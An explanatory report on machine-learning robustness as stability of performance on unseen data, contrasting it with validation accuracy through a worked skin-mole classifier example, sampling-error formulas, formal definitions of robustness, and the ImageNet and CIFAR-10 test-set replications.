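# Model robustness as stability on unseen data, and how it differs from validation accuracy

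## What a validation score measures, and why new data can disagree with it

In machine learning, a model's robustness can mean how stable its performance is when it moves from the data its developers assessed it on to data that played no part in building or choosing it. Developers usually report a validation score, which is the model's performance on labelled examples kept out of training and used to choose between versions of the model. The most common is validation accuracy, the share of those examples that the model labels correctly. A model with 90% validation accuracy may reach 89% on the next batch of data, or 75%. Researchers disagree about what a robust model should achieve on new data. Some want its performance to change little from the validation result, and some want it to do better than its validation score predicts. Others hold that every setting needs its own measurement.

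"Robustness" can also mean a model's resistance to inputs deliberately altered to fool it, such as a photograph with a faint pattern added so that the model mislabels it. This report uses the word for a separate property, stability on unseen data that nobody has tampered with. These data differ from the old data by chance or because they come from another time, place or group of people.

Many of the principles behind scoring models on held-out data appear in Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025). The practice became a norm after the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, began to give researchers public data for building models and to score those models on data the researchers had not seen.

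### Training, validation and test sets

Suppose a skin clinic wants a classifier that takes a photograph of a mole and returns "refer" or "leave". The clinic has 12,000 photographs labelled by specialists, and its team divides them at random into a training set of 8,000, a validation set of 2,000 and a test set of 2,000. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model's labels mostly match the specialists' labels on the training set. The team does this forty times with different model sizes and settings, scores all forty versions on the validation set and keeps the best, which labels 90% of the photographs correctly. The team uses the test set only once, after making this choice, to score that version. The next month, the clinic starts using the classifier on patients whose photographs are in none of the three sets.

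The score on the training set would be a poor guide to that month, because the parameters already fit the training photographs. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured how misleading such scores can be. They fitted models that predict death in hospital to samples from a trial of 20,207 injured patients, and scored each model on the sample it was fitted to. They used the c statistic, which is 0.5 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a model that gives every patient who died a higher risk than every patient who survived. A model fitted to all the patients scored 0.815. Models fitted to small samples (the smallest had 200 patients) scored anywhere from 0.7 to almost 1, and on average far too high.

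The validation set avoids this fault but has a milder one, because the team used it to choose the winning model. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) count any data used to choose settings or decide when to stop training as development data, whatever the team calls them. The purpose of the test set is to provide a score on data that did not influence any decision.

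Deciding how much data to hold out involves a tradeoff between training a good classifier and estimating its accuracy well. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that holding out a single example gives an estimate that is right on average but useless in any one case, while training on a single example and holding out the rest gives a very good estimate, but the classifier is very bad. Cross-validation eases this tradeoff by dividing the data into, say, five parts, training five times with a different part held out each time, and averaging the scores on the held-out parts. The average depends less on how any one split happens to divide the data, and *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) argues that the gain in precision is surprisingly large. However, the average is still a validation score if a team uses it to choose its model.

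Some medical statisticians advise against a single random split. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues argue that with few patients, it leaves too little data to build the model and too little to judge it. With very many patients, they argue, there is so little overfitting that the held-out part adds no information. They also warn that a team can keep re-splitting until it likes the result. Their objection applies less to the clinic, which has thousands of photographs and forty candidate models, than to a hospital with a few hundred records and one planned model.

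### The score on a sample and the score on the distribution

The clinic cares about the photographs it will take next, and the 2,000 in the validation set matter only as a sample of what turns up there. The probabilities with which different photographs and labels turn up in a given setting are that setting's distribution. This gives two accuracies for one model:

A_S = the share of the cases in sample S that the model labels correctly

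A_D = the probability that the model labels correctly a case picked at random from distribution D

A team can compute A_S but wants A_D, which nobody can observe directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify inferring A_D from A_S: the evaluation data are independent of the model, the cases are independent draws from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), and there are enough of them. A_S then gets close to A_D as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers. The same conditions let a team compare models or training methods by their expected performance on the task.

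None of the three conditions has to hold perfectly. A score can still be meaningful when the model depends somewhat on the evaluation data because its developers looked at earlier scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka note, however, that the guaranteed margin of error may become much wider and the sample needed much larger. For data that arrive over time, weaker assumptions about the stability of the process can replace the assumption of strictly independent draws.

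The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) states that under the i.i.d. assumption, where training and test cases come from the same distribution, every correlation that held in training will reappear at test time with the same characteristics. This includes correlations that have nothing to do with medicine. Suppose the clinic photographs its worrying moles in a specialist's room where the lamp gives a yellow tint. A classifier that relies on the tint will do well on both the validation and test sets, because the tint goes with the same diagnoses in both. Its accuracy on the clinic's distribution is in fact high, but the assumption no longer holds if the classifier is used at a clinic with different lamps.

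### Sampling error

Even when all the conditions hold, A_S differs from A_D by chance, and that difference is the sampling error. Each case is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability p, where p is A_D. One toss has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error of the accuracy:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

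Since p is unknown, the standard error is calculated from the observed accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every language model score, and calculates a 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For an accuracy of 90% on 2,000 photographs, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/2,000) = 0.0067, or 0.67 of a percentage point. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 1.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 88.7% to 91.3%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many photographs.

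When two scores are compared, both have sampling error. For separate samples, Miller calculates the standard error of the difference by adding the squares of the two standard errors and taking the square root. For two sets of 2,000 cases with scores of about 90%, the result is 0.95 percentage points. Chance alone can then easily produce a difference of up to 1.9 points, even if neither set was used to choose the model. A team that measures 90% on one set and 88.5% on the next does not yet have good evidence that anything changed.

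The interval formula fails on small samples because it relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many draws follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for fewer than a few hundred cases. Baygin and colleagues give a teaching example with 18 held-out cases, where one random split yields 14 correct answers (77.8%) and another yields 17 (94.4%). The second split may contain only one positive case, in which case its score is almost no evidence that the model can find positives.

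Related cases are a more common trap, because they make a sample look bigger than it is. Baygin and colleagues use this approximation for the effective sample size:

N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of rows, m the average number of rows per person and ρ the correlation between rows from the same person. Their example has 600 short stretches of brain recording, 20 from each of 30 people. With ρ = 0.6, the 600 rows count as about 48 independent ones. If the mole clinic's 2,000 validation photographs came from 500 patients, four each, with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 800 independent photographs, and the uncertainty would grow from 1.3 points to about 2.1. Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions are about one passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test of that kind, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when ignoring the grouping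 and 1.34 when allowing for it.

### The three parts of a deviation

A second clinic, in another town, adopts the classifier and labels 2,000 of its own photographs. The classifier gets 84.3% of them right. The deviation, the validation score minus the score on new data, is 5.7 points, far more than sampling error can explain.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image collections to check old scores against new pictures, split such a difference into three parts. They worked with error rates. In accuracies, with S for the validation set, D for the distribution it came from, S′ for the new sample and D′ for the distribution behind that, the split is:

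A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′)

The equation always holds because the middle quantities cancel. It is useful because each bracketed term has a different cause. The figures below for the two clinics are invented, and they assume that the true accuracies could be known, 88.8% at the first clinic and 85.0% at the second.

| Part | In the example | What would shrink it |
| --- | --- | --- |
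| Adaptivity gap, A_S − A_D | 90.0 − 88.8 = 1.2 points | A larger validation set, or less choosing by it |
| Distribution gap, A_D − A_D′ | 88.8 − 85.0 = 3.8 points | No sample size; only a model that copes better with the new setting, or a setting more like the old one |
| Sampling error of the new sample, A_D′ − A_S′ | 85.0 − 84.3 = 0.7 points | A larger new sample |

The adaptivity gap arises because the team used scores on S to choose the model. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) recalls a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another until they find one that seems to be linked with acne. Comparing forty versions of a classifier carries a similar risk, and the version with the highest score tends to owe part of it to luck with those 2,000 photographs. Strictly, the bracket also contains the validation set's sampling error, because A_S would differ slightly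 from A_D even if nobody had used it to choose a model.

A distribution gap can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. The second clinic may have older patients, another camera, or doctors who refer borderline moles more readily, so that the "correct" labels differ as well. Recht and colleagues point out that this term is a systematic difference between two ways of collecting data, not a result of chance, so collecting two million photographs from the second clinic would only make the estimate of it more precise. They also found the gap very hard to avoid. Although they followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could, they could not be sure that the new distribution matched the old.

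The remaining part is the sampling error of the new sample, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap. Because the new sample had no influence on the model, the ordinary formula for sampling error applies. With 10,000 cases, the error is at most about 1 percentage point either way at 95% confidence, and about 2 points at 99.99%.

In practice the second clinic has only the two scores, 90.0% and 84.3%. A large new sample makes the third part negligible, but Recht and colleagues see no way to separate the first two for a single model from those scores alone. The untouched test set at the first clinic can help. If the classifier scores 88.9% on it, that score estimates A_D without any effect from model selection, and most of the loss must come from the change of clinic. The estimate is uncertain by about 1.4 points, so an adaptivity gap as small as 1.2 would stay in doubt. Recht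 and colleagues had no such set. They note that one would have existed if the makers of the two image collections had drawn a second random test set at the start and hidden it for some years.

Any of the parts can be negative. If the second clinic's moles were easier to judge, the distribution gap might be −1.2 and cancel the adaptivity gap exactly. The deviation would then be near zero even though the model's validation score was too high.

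### What "validation" and "unseen" can mean

"Validation" often means different things in machine learning and medicine. In machine learning, it is the tuning step, in which developers compare versions of a model. In medicine, as in everyday speech, it often means checking a finished product, and "external validation" means testing a finished model on patients from another place or time. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, read 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images. The word referred to tuning alone in 58.7% of them, to testing alone in 36.8%, and to both in 4.5%. The share that meant tuning alone was almost the same in medical journals (58.8%) as in others (58.3%). A reader who mistakes a tuning score for a test result on new patients will overestimate how well the model has been proven.

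Some guidelines recommend clearer terms. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for clinical prediction models, replaces "validation data" with "evaluation data". *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* recommends always naming the kind of validation, such as five-fold cross-validation or external validation. Usage is inconsistent even within machine learning. Most papers on ImageNet, the larger of the two collections that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, both develop and test their models on its official validation set, so Recht and colleagues use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet.

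"Unseen" also has several meanings. The clinic's validation photographs were not used in training, but the team used them to choose the model. Its test photographs were used for neither. The same is true of the photographs from the second town, which also come from a setting that contributed nothing to the model. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for bone and joint research, asks authors to state whether a test set is internal, meaning held out from the same population, or external. For robustness, "new data" means data used in neither training nor selection, whether it comes from the old setting or a new one.

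Data can fail that standard even when no test case enters the training set. Baygin and colleagues describe a dataset of 60 cases with random labels and 10,000 measurements of noise, on which a valid method can beat 50% accuracy only by luck. Selecting the most promising measurements using all 60 cases, then cross-validating, gave an accuracy of 93.3%. Accuracy fell to 51.7% when the selection used only the training portion of each split.

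The data also has to be split by the right unit, such as the photograph, the patient or the clinic. If a patient is already in the training set, the classifier may do well on a second photograph of them by recognising their skin. That is a fair test for an app that follows the same people for years. For a clinic that expects new patients, Baygin and colleagues would keep all of a patient's photographs on one side of the split. For a claim about clinics the model has never served, they would hold out whole clinics.

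## Robustness as a small change from the validated result

The second clinic in the mole example takes 1,000 photographs a month. Its managers chose the classifier for its 90% validation score, so they expect about 100 wrong answers a month and have set aside enough specialist time to deal with them. But the classifier is only 84.3% accurate there, so it makes 157 mistakes, and the managers have set aside no time for the other 57. A classifier that scored 85% both in validation and at the clinic would make nearly as many mistakes, 150, but the managers would have planned for all of them. The main argument for defining robustness as stability is that people plan around the performance a developer promises, so they need it to hold.

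In *Machine Learning Robustness*, a guide for managers from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, Woods (2022) defines robustness as "the degree that a model's performance changes when using new data versus training data". Ideally, the change is small. Woods gives two reasons to care about robustness. First, people lose trust in a tool that behaves unpredictably. Second, a change in performance can be a symptom of another problem, such as an attack, an undetected bias or a change in the data, so even a drop that is harmless in itself deserves attention.

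The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness in similar terms. Their *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines it as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any ...", including hardware failure as well as changes in the data. No system could meet this definition literally, and the document's assessment procedure begins more modestly, by stating which properties should hold and to what degree.

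### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition that makes those choices explicit. It has four parts.

The target is whatever should stay stable. For the mole classifier it is accuracy in use, though a team could also choose the model's individual predictions or their explanations. The choice of target can hide a failure. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified specialists during development. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. If the target had been accuracy on only the images it graded, the model might have looked stable while many patients got no result.

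The modifier is whatever might disturb the target, usually the distribution of cases the model is used on. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier being considered, for instance a move to any of the five clinics that plan to adopt the classifier. The tolerance is the largest change in the target that the users will accept. Freiesleben and Grote would set it much lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

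Their formula combines the four parts:

for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance, while d measures the distance between two values of the target. The notation do(M = m) comes from the statistics of causation and means that someone sets M to the value m rather than observing that value. The change can be hypothetical, as long as the target would stay stable if someone made it. The difference between setting and observing a value matters when a team wants to know why a score fell. A clinic with a new camera may also have older patients, so comparing two clinics does not isolate the effect of the camera. Photographing the same moles with both cameras would isolate it.

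For the mole classifier, T is accuracy, with a validated value of 90%. M is the distribution of photographs and labels, D consists of the five settings below, d is the absolute difference in percentage points, and α is 5 points. The classifier is robust if its accuracy stays between 85% and 95% in all five settings. The scores are invented, like the others in this example.

| Setting | Accuracy | Deviation |
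| --- | --- | --- |
| First clinic, following month | 88.8% | 1.2 points |
| Clinic with a newer camera | 91.0% | −1.0 points |
| Clinic with different lamps | 87.0% | 3.0 points |
| Private practice | 87.5% | 2.5 points |
| Clinic in the second town | 84.3% | 5.7 points |

The classifier fails because of the second town, but that verdict depends on the starting point. Accuracy on the first clinic's untouched test set was 88.9%. Measured from that score, the loss in the second town is 4.6 points, which is within the tolerance. If the classifier had scored 99% on its training photographs, Woods's definition, which starts from the training data, would give a deviation of 14.7 points, 9 of which would already have been present at the first clinic. Managers who planned around a published validation score need the deviation from that score. A researcher studying the effect of the change of clinic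 should start from the test score, which was not inflated by choosing the model on the validation set.

Freiesleben and Grote distinguish robustness from generalization, which they define as low error on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. They regard generalization as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A classifier that relies on the yellow tint of one clinic's lamps can generalize without being robust. They also argue that robustness is relative to the model's initial performance, and that a model that fits its training data poorly will most likely do poorly after a shift too.

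Freiesleben and Grote's formula does not make good generalization necessary for robustness, because it sets no level for T. A model with 55% accuracy in all five settings satisfies it. They add the condition separately, holding that an analysis of robustness is only meaningful once a model generalizes well enough.

### Measuring the change

The formula doesn't specify the distance d, and different choices of d can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a weaker mole classifier falls from 60% to 54.3%, losing exactly as many points as the original.

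| Measure of the change | 90.0% to 84.3% | 60.0% to 54.3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute deviation | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Deviation relative to the validation score | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Increase in the number of errors | 57% | 14% |
| Loss of the margin over coin-tossing (50%) | 14% | 57% |

The weaker classifier loses a larger share of its score, but the stronger one has the larger proportional increase in errors. Absolute deviation suits the planning argument best because it converts directly into extra mistakes. A drop of 5.7 points means 57 more mistakes per 1,000 photographs for either classifier. The relative measures are more useful for comparing tasks with very different scores, but a reader has to know which one a developer used.

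*Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a signal processing tutorial with examples from wireless sensing and communication, distinguishes two-sided robustness, which limits change in either direction, from one-sided robustness, which limits only change for the worse. With a two-sided tolerance of 5 points, the classifier would fail at a clinic where it reached 96%, even though higher accuracy is no reason to reject it. The two-sided version makes sense for monitoring a classifier already in use, because a sudden rise in accuracy may mean that staff have stopped photographing the difficult moles.

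A model can also have stable outputs without a stable score. The second part of the ISO/IEC series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. A classifier that returns "leave" for every photograph of a mole is perfectly stable in this sense. Its accuracy equals the share of moles that are harmless, which might be 95% at a general clinic and 80% at one where doctors refer suspicious cases. Its score would then be 15 percentage points lower at the second clinic, even though its output never changes.

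### Worst case, average and distance

Freiesleben and Grote's definition sets a worst-case requirement. Because it applies "for every m", even the largest deviation in the domain must be no more than the tolerance. The mole classifier meets the tolerance in four out of five settings, and its average deviation is only 2.3 points, but it still fails the definition. Freiesleben and Grote accept this consequence, writing that a single outlier can break robustness, however unlikely that outlier is.

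An average would be less strict, but it can mislead. If performance falls 6 points at one clinic and rises 6 at another, the average change is zero, even though the model does worse for patients at the first. A weighted average also needs a probability for each setting, and Freiesleben and Grote point out that developers often lack the information to assign one.

Judging by the worst case also has a weakness, because the verdict depends on who chooses the domain. The classifier passes if the second town is left out, but it might fail badly if someone adds a clinic that takes its pictures by phone in dim rooms. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user. They see little sense in a universal domain, because every model's performance drops on some distributions.

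Chance also affects the worst score more than the average. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 90% at each of 20 clinics, and each clinic tests it on 500 photographs. The standard error of each score is 1.3 points, and the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 87.5% by chance alone. A team that applies a worst-case rule to many small samples will therefore reject some stable models.

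Testing can cover each of five clinics, but it cannot cover every lamp setting between warm white and daylight, because there are infinitely many. Testing some of those settings can reveal a failure but cannot rule out failures in the rest. ISO/IEC wrote in 2023 that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but that proving it requires some form of formal analysis. Formal analysis can prove, for example, that no change to any single pixel will alter a network's label for a given image, but it can be hard to apply to large networks.

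Reporting worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over a list of named groups, applies the same caution within one dataset. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 validation photographs show light skin and 200 show dark skin, and the classifier gets 91.5% of the light-skin photographs and 76.5% of the dark-skin photographs right. Its overall accuracy is 90%. At a clinic where half the photographs show dark skin, it would be 84%, with no change in accuracy within either group. If only the mix of groups changes, overall accuracy cannot fall below the worst group's 76.5%.

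A team can calculate that floor without any new data. But a score from 200 photographs is uncertain by about 5.9 points either way, and the method covers only the groups somebody thought to name. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raises the problem of subsets a dataset's creators never considered, such as different lighting conditions.

A curve of accuracy against distance from the validation data gives more detail than any single number. One classifier may lose a point with every step away from the original clinic, while another holds 90% for most of the range and then collapses. Both may have the same worst deviation, but a nearby clinic would be better off with the second. The distance is hard to measure, however. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the cases of one distribution would have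 to move to turn it into the other. If this is measured in pixel values, a new lamp moves a photograph a long way because it tints every pixel, while a slightly more ragged edge on the mole hardly moves it, even though a specialist would notice the edge at once. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, notes that researchers generally regard the right notion of distance as an open problem.

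The fragility measure reduces such a curve to a rate. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, who credit the measure to a 2023 paper by Long and co-authors, work with loss, a penalty for wrong or badly judged predictions. A developer picks a reference level of loss, τ, and looks for the smallest k that satisfies this condition:

(average loss on P) − τ ≤ k × (distance from P to the original data), for every distribution P

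For a fixed model, k is the steepest rate at which its loss rises above τ as the data move away. Suppose τ is 0.32, and three clinics at distances 1, 2 and 4 have average losses of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.44. Their losses exceed τ by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 per unit of distance. The middle clinic has the highest rate, although the furthest one has the highest loss. These three clinics show only that k is at least 0.04, because the condition covers every possible distribution.

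The measure does not apply directly to accuracy, because a tiny change to a photograph near the classifier's dividing line can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Li and colleagues assume that the loss changes at most in proportion to the change in the input.

They use fragility to train models, and compare it with a better-known method, distributionally robust optimization, in which the developer picks a radius around the original data and minimises the worst average loss inside it. Like Freiesleben and Grote's domain, the radius gives equal protection inside it and none outside. The fragility condition applies at any distance from the original data, but permits more loss as the distance grows.

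Li and colleagues derive upper limits on each method's loss in the new setting. For ordinary training, the limit grows with the full distance to the new data. For the radius method, it grows only with the part of the distance that lies outside the radius, and for the fragility method, it grows with the full distance multiplied by a smaller factor. But both methods add a penalty that grows as the developer asks for more protection. Li and colleagues' analysis favours the radius method when a developer knows how large the shift will be but not its direction. The fragility method can do better when the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size. The simulations concern stock-ordering problems, so they don't test whether fragility would rank image classifiers sensibly.

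### How strict a precise definition can be

A definition that demands the same safety margin around every case can stop a classifier from telling any cases apart. Suppose that whenever the classifier returns "refer", it must also return "refer" for every photograph within some fixed distance. Suppose also that a series of realistic pictures leads from a photograph of a melanoma to one of a harmless freckle, each within that distance of the last. If the classifier refers the melanoma, it must refer the next picture, and so on until it refers the freckle. It must therefore refer every mole or none. Hornischer proves this for any classifier whose realistic inputs form one connected space, in which small steps lead from any input to any other.

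His general theorem drops that assumption and does not define robustness at all. Instead, it uses four principles about behaviour that people can trust:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a model does not show a trustworthy behaviour on every input, there is some input on which it robustly does not show it.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that a small change to the input cannot trick the model into that behaviour.

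Each of the four principles sounds reasonable, but together they imply that if a model shows trustworthy behaviour on at least one input similar to a given input, it shows it on all such inputs. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox from the theory of knowledge, which starts from the claim that every truth can be known and concludes that every truth is already known. Someone who rejects any of the four principles need not accept the result.

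Hornischer compares three ways of making robustness precise. A fixed margin satisfies all four principles and so becomes trivial, which he takes as a sign that it is too strong. The theorem doesn't apply to a margin that may shrink without limit near a boundary, because such a margin violates the third principle. But this version is too weak, because typical neural networks would count as robust however badly they were trained. He finds a probabilistic version more promising, which requires only that the model behave the same way on most similar inputs, though he thinks it needs further work.

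Hornischer allows the "input" to include the distribution on which people use the model, so the argument applies to accuracy as well as to single photographs. Suppose a regulator required any classifier that reaches 85% accuracy at one clinic to reach 85% at every sufficiently similar clinic. If a chain of small differences connects all the clinics, the classifier must reach 85% at all of them or at none. Freiesleben and Grote's definition avoids this because it measures every change from a single starting point and only within a chosen domain, so reaching 85% at a clinic on the edge of the domain creates no requirement for similar clinics outside it.

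A graded rule, such as a loss of at most 1 point per step, also avoids the problem, because the losses can add up to 10 points over ten steps. Hornischer leaves open how much a quantitative notion of robustness could achieve in general.

### Stable but useless

The main objection to the stability view is that it counts a model that performs no better than chance as robust. A classifier that ignores the photograph and tosses a coin is right half the time at every clinic, regardless of the lighting, the patients or the share of dangerous moles. Apart from sampling error, its deviation is zero, so it stays within any tolerance over any domain.

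Adhikarla and colleagues accept this result, writing that robustness is "orthogonal to performance" and that a model that does very poorly on both training and test data can still count as robust because it is consistent. Keeping the two properties separate has some value. We can't tell from a score of 84.3% in the second town whether the classifier was mediocre from the start or performed worse after the move, and these problems have different remedies.

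Choosing a model by deviation alone can favor the less accurate one. Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 90% between the clinics and another's falls from 80% to 79%. The second is five times as stable by this measure, but it makes 210 mistakes per 1,000 photographs in the new clinic, while the first makes 100. The measure is biased toward models that had little accuracy to lose, and the coin-tosser is an extreme case.

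The usual reply is to require a minimum level of performance as well. Wang and colleagues build it into their definition, which has two conditions:

|h(ξ) − h(ξ₀)| ≤ l·ε whenever d(ξ, ξ₀) ≤ ε

h(ξ) ≤ t for every ξ in Ξ

Here h is a cost, such as the error rate, ξ is the circumstances, ξ₀ is the true circumstances, and Ξ is the set of all circumstances under consideration. If the circumstances differ by no more than ε, the cost may change by no more than l times ε. The cost must also stay at or below t throughout Ξ. If t is 20%, the coin-tosser fails this second condition because its error rate is 50%, while the original mole classifier meets it in the second town, where its error rate is 15.7%.

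Wang and colleagues also define a version that compares a model's loss with that of the best possible choice under the true circumstances, rather than with the model's own starting point. If the best classifier would make errors on 8% of the first clinic's photographs, the coin-tosser's error rate is 42 percentage points worse, however steady it is. This version resolves the objection, but nobody knows the best possible error rate, so a team would have to use the best model it could find as the comparison.

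The fragility measure also includes a minimum level of performance, because at distance zero the condition requires the average loss on the original data to be no higher than τ. This protection depends on the choice of τ. If a developer sets τ to the maximum possible loss, every model, including the coin-tosser, has a fragility of zero.

A limit on deviation is worth adding to a minimum level where people act on the validation score itself, or where they want a warning that something has changed. Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 97% at validation to 86%, and the minimum is 85%. If managers had stopped having a second doctor check the results because of the 97%, the fall does harm even though the classifier stays above the minimum. But if the developer had promised only "at least 85%", the classifier still meets the requirement, and a 5-point limit on deviation would reject it for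 no good reason.

Even together, the two conditions can favour the worse model. With a minimum of 85% and a tolerance of 5 points, a classifier that falls from 86% to 85% passes and one that falls from 95% to 89% fails, although the second is more accurate on both the original and the new data. Effective robustness avoids penalising a model for a high original score by comparing its accuracy on the new data with that of ordinary models that had the same original score.

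## Robustness as doing better on new data than the validation score predicts

The simplest prediction is that a model will score the same on new data as on the validation set, apart from sampling error. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested this with their two rebuilt image collections, and every model they tried scored lower on the new images. But the drops were so regular that a model's original score predicted its new score well. Effective robustness uses this kind of prediction as the baseline for judging whether a model does better than expected.

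### The rebuilt test sets

CIFAR-10 contains very small images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains much larger images in 1,000 classes. Researchers had competed for the best score on both for almost ten years.

Recht and colleagues collected the new pictures from the same sources as the old ones. The CIFAR-10 pictures came from a larger collection called Tiny Images, and the ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team used only Flickr photographs from around the time of the originals, because some things, such as mobile phones, had since changed a great deal. Paid students had labelled the original CIFAR-10 pictures, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new ones. For ImageNet, the team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, as the original project had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition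 of one class and selected the pictures that belonged to it.

At least ten workers looked at each ImageNet candidate, and the share who selected a picture is its selection frequency. The team then chose ten pictures per class with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals.

The new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000 pictures and the new ImageNet set has 10,000. The team kept both small compared with the original collections, in case the original makers had already taken the easier pictures from each source. The ImageNet half of the experiment uses the official validation set as its original pictures, so it compares validation accuracy directly with accuracy on new data.

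The models covered a decade of research, from methods that predate modern neural networks to the best networks of 2018. They lost 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Deviation | Rank, original and new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 1, 1 |
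| CIFAR-10: random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 points | 4, 1 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 64, 64 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points | 65, 65 |

The models' ranking hardly changed on the new images. Someone who had picked a network by its original ImageNet score would still have picked one of the best, but would have overestimated its accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Recht and colleagues compare the drop in accuracy to about five years of progress in the field.

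A straight line describes the results on each collection well:

CIFAR-10: acc_new = 1.69 × acc_orig − 72.7

ImageNet: acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2

The slope of new accuracy against original accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet. Since both slopes are above 1, models with higher original accuracy lost less accuracy on the new data. On the ImageNet line, a model with 60% original accuracy loses 13.6 points and one with 80% loses 11.4. Recht and colleagues concluded that years of competition on the same test images were an unlikely cause of the drop, because such competition should have made later models' gains shrink on new images.

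### Why the new pictures were harder

Recht and colleagues tried retuning the models and training them on part of the new test set, but neither explained the size of the drop. Choosing the pictures differently had a much larger effect. They assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates, again with correct labels. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. Accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points depending on how they chose the pictures, which is as large as the difference between the weakest and strongest networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and its close equivalents.

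The drop in accuracy therefore depends heavily on how recognisable the pictures are. Recht and colleagues tried to keep recognisability constant by matching selection frequencies, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching itself made the new set harder.

Ten workers' votes give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select a picture. Suppose eight out of ten select a new Flickr photograph. Many Flickr search results are poor examples of their class, so this photograph is more likely to be one that 70% of all workers would select, and that got an extra vote by chance, than one that 90% would select. ImageNet's makers had already removed most of their poor examples, so an ImageNet picture with the same eight votes is probably a better example. Matching pictures by votes therefore tends to pair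 ImageNet pictures with harder Flickr ones.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model in which the new set becomes a mixture of ImageNet-like pictures and pictures typical of the Flickr pool:

share of ImageNet-like pictures = n / (n + α + β)

Here n is the number of workers per picture, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies on Flickr. If α and β are both 2, ten workers per picture give a set that is 71% ImageNet-like and 29% Flickr-like. With forty workers, the ImageNet-like share rises to 91%, and it reaches 100% only with infinitely many.

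Engstrom and colleagues then had forty new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Adjusting for the new measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard statistical correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6, and a fuller model of the noise brought it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last figure depends on that model's assumptions, but even the crudest adjustment removes half of the drop. Engstrom and colleagues also found the effect in the original data, where matching pictures using five workers' votes instead of ten increased the drop from 12 points to 14.

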